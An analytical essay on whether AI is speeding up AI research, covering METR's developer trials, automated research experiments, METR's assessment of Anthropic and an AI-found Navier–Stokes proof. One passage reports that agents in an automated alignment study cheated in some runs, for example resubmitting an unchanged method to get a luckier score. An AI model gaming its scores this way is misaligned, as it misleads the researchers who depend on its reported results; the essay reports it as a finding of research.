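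Naam also questions v in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He argues that running many AI agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder problems. On hard problems, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop. If he is right, v could be far smaller for copies of one model than for human researchers, who differ in training and experience. Historical estimates of the return to research, which come from human teams, would then be too high for AI. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data on this than he would like.

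### Growth in computing power

All these thresholds assume a fixed stock of chips, but the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback strengthens the loop. The total feedback can therefore exceed 1 even if the software feedback alone does not. The economic loop is slower, though, because companies have to build data centres, and it may run short of electricity or capital.

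AI progress can thus accelerate for years without self-sustaining feedback. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, cites METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also cites the sceptics' reply that the company's spending on computing is growing even faster. If the extra chips explain most of the improvement, progress will slow when companies can no longer afford to buy them at the same rate.

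### Refinements and major advances

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how the feedback could pass the threshold and then fade. Suppose the total computation a model needs is the sum of two equal parts, and AI can help reduce only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that part, the model would still need half as much computation as before. Progress would spurt, then slow when the other part became the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

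They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as running an existing model more efficiently, and less with new architectures. This is close to the distinction between refinements and major advances. In Gundlach's study, a new architecture accounted for most of the gains in efficiency, so an AI that excelled only at refinements would have missed the largest source of progress. This weakness would not show up in the ECI or the usual efficiency figures for some time, because both measures combine the two kinds of improvement.

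The separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might come across a method for learning from far less data, or for continuing to learn while in use. Many sceptics think these abilities require another major advance.

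## Experiments in which AI systems do or assist research

Many of the uplift figures in the growth models come from people's guesses about their own productivity. Experiments can replace those guesses with measurements, either by timing people with and without AI or by letting AI systems do research alone. Most of these experiments last only hours or days, so they are better evidence about the small steps of research than about the long waits between major advances.

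### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known experiment found that AI made experienced software developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

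The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40 percent. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations, including the size of the projects and the developers' limited experience with AI tools, and found evidence for five. They stressed that many of these were specific to the setting, and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

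The size of the developers' error matters for the growth models. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it took 80, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If the workers in METR's later survey made the same error, their estimated gains of 1.4- to 2-fold would correspond to actual effects between a 6 percent loss and a 34 percent gain. People may have become better at judging their speed since then, but nobody has shown this.

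The tasks took two hours on average, and METR asked developers to split up anything longer. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have helped more, and important tasks that would have been daunting without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

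METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, though neither result rules out a small slowdown.

The researchers consider even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any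 one task had taken.

A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers don't submit the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 4 percent of the time on two thirds of a developer's work and 90 percent on the rest. If the developer submits only the first kind of task, the trial measures a saving of 4 percent, when the true saving is about 33 percent. Becker and colleagues think the missing tasks and developers are a minority, which limits the error, but the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI.

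METR (2026) also used a survey. Surveys are cheap, but people find complicated numerical questions hard to answer accurately. The survey asked separately about speed and the value of the work, which is sensible because someone who finishes twice as many tasks may have added mostly unimportant ones.

A more promising solution is to give everyone AI and the same task, and vary only the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot covered only one task, and it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

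Tests of AI systems working alone have a similar problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Small improvements with an automatic score

AI systems have made some of their fastest progress on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

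Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison with people also leaves out how far a person would get in a week. Still, AI can now take over a step that would take a skilled researcher most of a working day, and it does so much better than a year earlier.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, automated a series of such steps. His agent changed the code for training a small language model, trained the model for up to five minutes and kept the change only if the score improved. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model, its training time fell by 11 percent (from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous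 ML*).

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automatic search methods that companies had used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from previous experiments and search the internet. His experiment cannot settle the argument because, as *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* points out, it was not a controlled study, and it did not measure what AutoML or a person would have found in the same two days.

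The agent worked on a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so the loop was not recursive self-improvement either. The loop might also reject the beginnings of a major advance, because it discards any change that lowers the score, even if two further changes would have turned it into a better design. A method that helps only large models would also fail the five-minute test. Karpathy expects companies to use many agents together and try the most promising ideas on larger and larger models. That would show how an advantage grows with scale, but only for ideas that already have some promise in a small model.

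### Open-ended research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents more freedom but still scored their results automatically. An alignment failure is unwanted behaviour by an AI model, such as deceiving people or agreeing with their mistakes. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could read a survey of earlier research and see each other's results, and they worked for up to 48 hours.

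The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, even on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

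Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Some methods score well by luck, so the best of 150 looks better than it is. The agents' advantage was that they could make many attempts cheaply, at about $4 an hour in AI usage compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. The variety of methods they tried stayed flat or fell slightly as their scores rose, which suggests they mostly found better versions of familiar ideas.

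The experiment also supports Cindy Wu's point that much of the work is defining a measure that a system cannot cheat. When the agents optimised for a single test, their gains did not carry over to others, so the researchers had to combine three to five tests for each failure. They also had to exclude the 2.4 percent of runs in which agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score.

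In another trial, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to develop training for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model did nearly as well as the released Opus 4.8 on the ten failures. AI helped to build AI in this trial, but only for a narrow set of behaviours that people already knew how to measure.

Anthropic describes an earlier project on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. AI agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

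Without an automatic score, Opus 4.8 did much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether a language model's personality can be separated into adjustable traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results, a method the study calls shadow evaluation.

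The agents did nearly all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people fixed only one software bug. But the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started well, with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They did badly once those ideas ran into problems. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, on weak evidence, and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, with 110 hours still left. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents added qualifications instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, so faster engineering would probably not have changed the outcome.

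Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which Kirgis and colleagues list as a possible bias. However, they repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had restricted its abilities in advanced AI research.

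Chen's and Kirgis's agents ran on the same model, so the difference in their results must come largely from the tasks and the setup. Chen's agents received a score after every attempt, and only their best result counted. Kirgis's agents each handed in one paper and received written criticism, which is harder to act on. Chen's agents also began each attempt in a fresh session, while Kirgis's gradually lost track of their instructions over six days. Better software around the model might therefore remove part of the difference.

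In both experiments, the difficulty was in telling whether a project was making progress when no number would show it. Neither suggests that a lack of initial ideas was the main obstacle, since Chen's agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, and Kirgis's started with good ideas. Progress is often hard to judge in the search for a major advance too, because an early version of a new principle may perform worse than the mature methods it will eventually replace.

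AI's judgement about research may be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed several models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models had a better suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

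AI systems are also completing longer research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. These tasks are still far shorter than the interval between major advances, which is measured in years.

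### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Research outside computing often depends on practical skill, which AI can describe but not perform without a robot. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such descriptions help. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received training in the tasks.

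AI did not improve the main outcome, which was completing all three of these tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without it.

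The chatbots gave usable instructions for standard procedures like growing cells, but for the DNA task they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

AI made a much bigger difference in biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. This suggests that part of the difficulty in Hong's trial was turning advice into physical work. Better advice could prevent failed attempts, though it would not make cells grow faster.

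The chatbots in Hong's trial date from mid-2025, so the null result is weak evidence about what AI can do now. It is even weaker evidence about whether AI helps experienced biologists, who already know how to do most of what the beginners had to learn.

### An experiment that would come closer

In all these experiments, somebody had already chosen the question or task and decided how to judge the result. Most of the work took hours or days, and even the laboratory trial lasted only eight weeks. A major advance may take years, so none of the experiments tests whether AI shortens the wait for one.

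Evidence that doesn't come from experiments has a different weakness, because it lacks a comparison. AI has solved open mathematical problems, but nobody knows how long people would have taken to solve them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines research across a whole company, but there is no otherwise identical company without AI to compare it with.

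A better test could build on shadow evaluation but be much larger and longer. The organisers would choose problems that seem to need a new method, such as learning from far less data, and recruit 200 research teams. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get the latest AI systems. The rest would get systems from two years earlier, since few researchers would agree to work without any. All teams would have the same computing power for experiments. After three years, judges would count the new methods that worked in much larger models and that outside researchers had begun to use. The judges would not know which systems each team had used.

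Major advances are too rare for such a count. If they arrive at random, once every 25 years on average, there would be none in a three-year trial involving the entire field about nine times out of ten. The judges would have to count lesser discoveries instead. Suppose 100 teams with older AI each make one every 50 years on average, or about six in total over three years. If newer AI doubled the rate, the 100 teams using it would make about twelve. But even if newer AI made no difference, those teams would make at least twelve of the eighteen discoveries by chance about one time in eight. If newer AI quadrupled the rate, they would make about 24 discoveries to the other teams' six, and a lead that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

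The organisers could also record when each team had its idea, when the idea first worked in a small experiment, and when it worked at full scale. Those dates would help separate the time people spend thinking from the time they spend waiting for experiments.

Even a clear result would apply to major advances only if AI speeds them up about as much as lesser discoveries. The organisers would have to keep replacing both groups' AI systems during the three years to maintain the two-year difference, so the result would be an average over several generations of AI and partly out of date by the time the experiment ended.

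## Observation of AI-assisted research inside companies

AI companies can follow their own research for years, from the first idea to the finished model, which no experiment has done. However, the companies decide which figures to publish. If AI has already sped up the whole process, the intervals between major advances may have begun to shrink, contrary to premise 3 of the long-interval argument.

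The most detailed outside study of such records is METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

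In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what the company shared, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency and forecasts for a future model. METR wanted to know whether progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

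In answers published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, METR's view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it had no confidence in this conclusion.

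People still ran the research, and staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This still falls short of the recursive self-improvement that Good imagined.

### How METR measured the rate of progress

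METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimated acceleration depends on where the trend is assumed to bend. In Anthropic's figures from the launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9-fold) if the bend is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.3-fold) if it is placed one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. The second estimate is based on very few models and only two months of data.

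METR's figure was higher than the 1.7-fold acceleration Anthropic had estimated when it released a model called Haiku 5.5, because METR included three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes these models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after it.

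A single jump would affect the long-interval argument much less than a lasting increase in pace, which could shorten every interval. If Anthropic had gained eight months' progress at once and then returned to its old pace, the next major advance might come eight months sooner, but later intervals would be as long as before.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would necessarily make 1.9 an overestimate.

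METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 30 percent higher than METR's baseline, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.5. METR's text, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also gives reasons the estimate may be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

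### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had not expected such a large effect. Research gets harder, and progress in AI has depended heavily on growing amounts of computation, so doubling the overall rate of progress would require a remarkable increase in something else. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from steadily growing computation, and that half continued as before, the contribution from everything else had to triple for the total to double. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

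According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that these could not explain how long it had lasted. In METR's view, causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI became more important later.

The 80 percent estimate is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all of Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for this estimate, and the evidence that remains is much weaker.

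Some of the evidence comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff in October. People using the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. The Decoder describes an earlier survey, in March, that asked 130 employees about Mythos Preview. The median answer was a fourfold gain, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

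Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain literally to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The essay says it is very unlikely that AI was that useful.

Large gains on some tasks can still amount to a doubling overall. If AI makes 55 percent of a research process 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process goes only twice as fast. Employees may be thinking of the 55 percent that sped up when they answer a poll.

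Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implies a large gain. He found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, each researcher is more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried.

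Such results are sensitive to the weight given to coding in research, as a simple formula roughly shows. If that weight is one third and other work has not changed, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With a weight of one fifth, output rises only about 1.5-fold. Kwa's assumption about quality is also doubtful, since Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its employees' in late 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

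### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

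ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. This is a reasonable motive for keeping the methods secret, but it does not make the conclusion easier to verify.

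METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) complained that the public received the conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment but wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

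The redactions make it especially hard to assess the argument that major advances are decades apart. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might have shown whether Anthropic's gains came from hundreds of refinements or from one new method, which benchmark scores cannot show.

The direction of any bias is unclear. METR admitted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, but evidence that its research had become dangerously fast might deter them. METR's earlier scepticism is mildly reassuring. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

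### Anthropic's estimates from August to November

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for the rate of progress. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post about the company's August risk report, quotes it as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, by the time it reaches that threshold.

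In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the company was still below the threshold. The staff survey had problems with sample size and framing, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The company had lost some confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version put the speedup just below twofold. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be more than twofold.

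METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

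In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. METR's finding of "around twice" in November sounds like a contradiction, but there are several ways in which both could be right:

- METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so its data are compatible with a rate slightly below double.
- METR used results from models that finished training in September and October. Anthropic had less recent data in September, and a doubling has to last for some time before anyone can call it sustained.
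- METR measured acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, its own effect is only about 1.8-fold, which is below two.
- METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping researchers. Compared with a period before AI assistance, the acceleration could be larger.

The last two points work in opposite directions, so Anthropic could be on either side of its threshold depending on how it interprets the wording. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish wrote only that AI was speeding up research and that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position relative to the threshold. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch headline according to which Anthropic had warned that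 it was very close to recursive self-improvement. Such a warning is weaker evidence than a measured rate, since "very close" could mean months or years.

In September, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the data and expected Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

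Claude does not necessarily speed up the tasks it leads. Even if it did its 26 percent of the work instantly, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast unless the other 74 percent also sped up. Most of a doubling in speed would have to come from work that people still led, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. Todd's extrapolation also assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, although companies probably automate the easiest work first.

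### OpenAI's research tasks

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has published estimates of its own progress in the *Research acceleration* posts. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

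Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks in September and concluded that they showed little change. If models keep scoring higher on benchmarks but do about as well as before on actual research, the benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing researchers. OpenAI later reported that its agents' success rates had at least doubled between March and October, which fits this reading less well. Naam wrote before those figures came out, so his conclusion may be out of date, though the two sets of results may cover different tasks.

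Doubling an agent's success rate does not double the speed of research. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 23 percent of the time and the person has to do the task after each failure, the average time is about 2.8 hours, only slightly less than without the agent. With a 46 percent success rate, as in OpenAI's October results for tasks of about this length, the average falls to 2.1 hours, which is about 1.4 times as fast as working without the agent. Faster checking would help almost as much as a better agent.

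### Faster coding without equally fast releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent, while the number of software releases grew by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match, so the additional releases may not have been worth much to users.

These figures are roughly what Amdahl's law predicts if coding makes up a little over a third of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times faster (an increase of 180 percent) would make the whole process about 1.3 times faster. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, would then take up nearly five sixths of the time.

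The comparison with AI research is imperfect, because a company that expects coding to take almost no effort can reorganise around it, and AI may soon speed up other steps. But Anthropic's own figures have a similar pattern, with eight times as much code and only about twice the rate of progress. Forecasters who measure overall research progress by its fastest-growing part will expect major advances much too soon.

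### What a doubled rate means for a 25-year interval

If AI doubled the speed of every step toward the next major advance, a 25-year interval would shrink to 12.5 years. It would shrink to about 19 years with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and to about 8 years with its upper figure of 3. These results assume that the speedup applies from the start of the interval and stays constant.

| Change in the rate of progress | Length of a 25-year interval |
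|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 19 years |
| Twice as fast | 12.5 years |
| 3 times as fast | 8 years |
| Twice as fast, but only for half of the work | 19 years |
| Twice as fast now, then doubling again every year | 3.3 years |

If the rate kept doubling every year, the interval between major advances would be less than half as long as even METR's upper figure for the present rate implies. If the rate doubled only once and stayed there, the wait for a singularity could still be long, because four successive advances would take 50 years instead of 100. That is a major change, but 50 years is still much further ahead than most people plan. If the doubled rate then doubled again every year, all four advances would take about five years.

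METR's evidence cannot establish the last row. METR found a single acceleration, of about twofold over about a year, and considered further acceleration a significant risk because it had seen no clear bottleneck. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that bottlenecks could appear or the estimates could be wrong. METR looked for bottlenecks only 12 months ahead, which is a small part of even a 12.5-year interval.

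AI assistance has so far had little effect on when the next major advance will arrive. If all research toward that advance had gone twice as fast since October 2025, researchers would have gained one extra year of progress out of 25 by October 2026.

### Benchmark scores and major advances

Even that extra year depends on the assumption that AECI points measure progress toward a major advance. Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check, unlike much of people's work. Even in programming, passing such a check is not always enough. METR found in March 2026, according to its *Notes*, that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark.

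Scores can also rise because developers refine an existing advance, as they did for years with the transformer. A company that used AI to speed up that refinement would improve its scores faster, but would not necessarily find the next advance any sooner.

The best argument for a connection is that faster refinement produces better assistants and more efficient software, which let researchers test more unusual ideas with the same chips. Faster refinement might also make the next major advance unnecessary. People who expect present methods to reach human-level research ability with enough refinement can reasonably treat METR's finding as evidence for an earlier date. The finding should matter much less to those who think a new way of learning from far less data has to come first, because AECI scores do not measure how close anyone is to finding one.

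The timing of major advances is another reason for caution. Benchmark scores rose more slowly in METR's baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, than in the year that followed. Yet the baseline period includes the arrival of reasoning models, the most recent of the five major advances in machine learning, while the following year contains no widely recognised advance of that size.

A major advance may have gone unrecognised because it is too recent or because Anthropic has kept it secret. Reasoning models may also have taken a year or more to produce most of their benefits. In either case, a major advance would have caused part of the acceleration, rather than the acceleration bringing a major advance closer.

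## Cases from mathematics, biology and chip manufacture

Company records measure the overall speed of research, but they rarely separate time spent thinking from time spent waiting for something physical. By Amdahl's law, that split determines how much AI can shorten the interval between advances, and it differs sharply between fields. A mathematician needs little besides time to think, while a new drug has to go through years of trials in patients, and a new kind of chip requires machines that may take decades to develop.

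### Two old problems in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can grow to infinity in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution.

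OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved the problem in early September, 88 hours after the first agents started. They found that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid at rest into a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

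People chose the problem and steered the search. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents and tried some easier problems at the same time. About 100 agents solved one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems, showed them this solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups. They had started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour can help even if it is false, because it makes an expensive search seem worth trying. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the agents cost millions of dollars to run.

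Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do at most 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century of continuous work. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, roughly the length of a million books. Much of the speed therefore came from working in parallel. This is some evidence against Naam's view that extra agents do little for hard problems, but OpenAI did not report how far a smaller group would have got, and the model was also new, which may explain part of the result.

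The proof has passed its computer check, but mathematicians take longer to accept a result and have not yet accepted this one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof yet found by AI, if it survives further scrutiny. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay described the problem on 11 September as "apparently" settled and promised an unhurried review. Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

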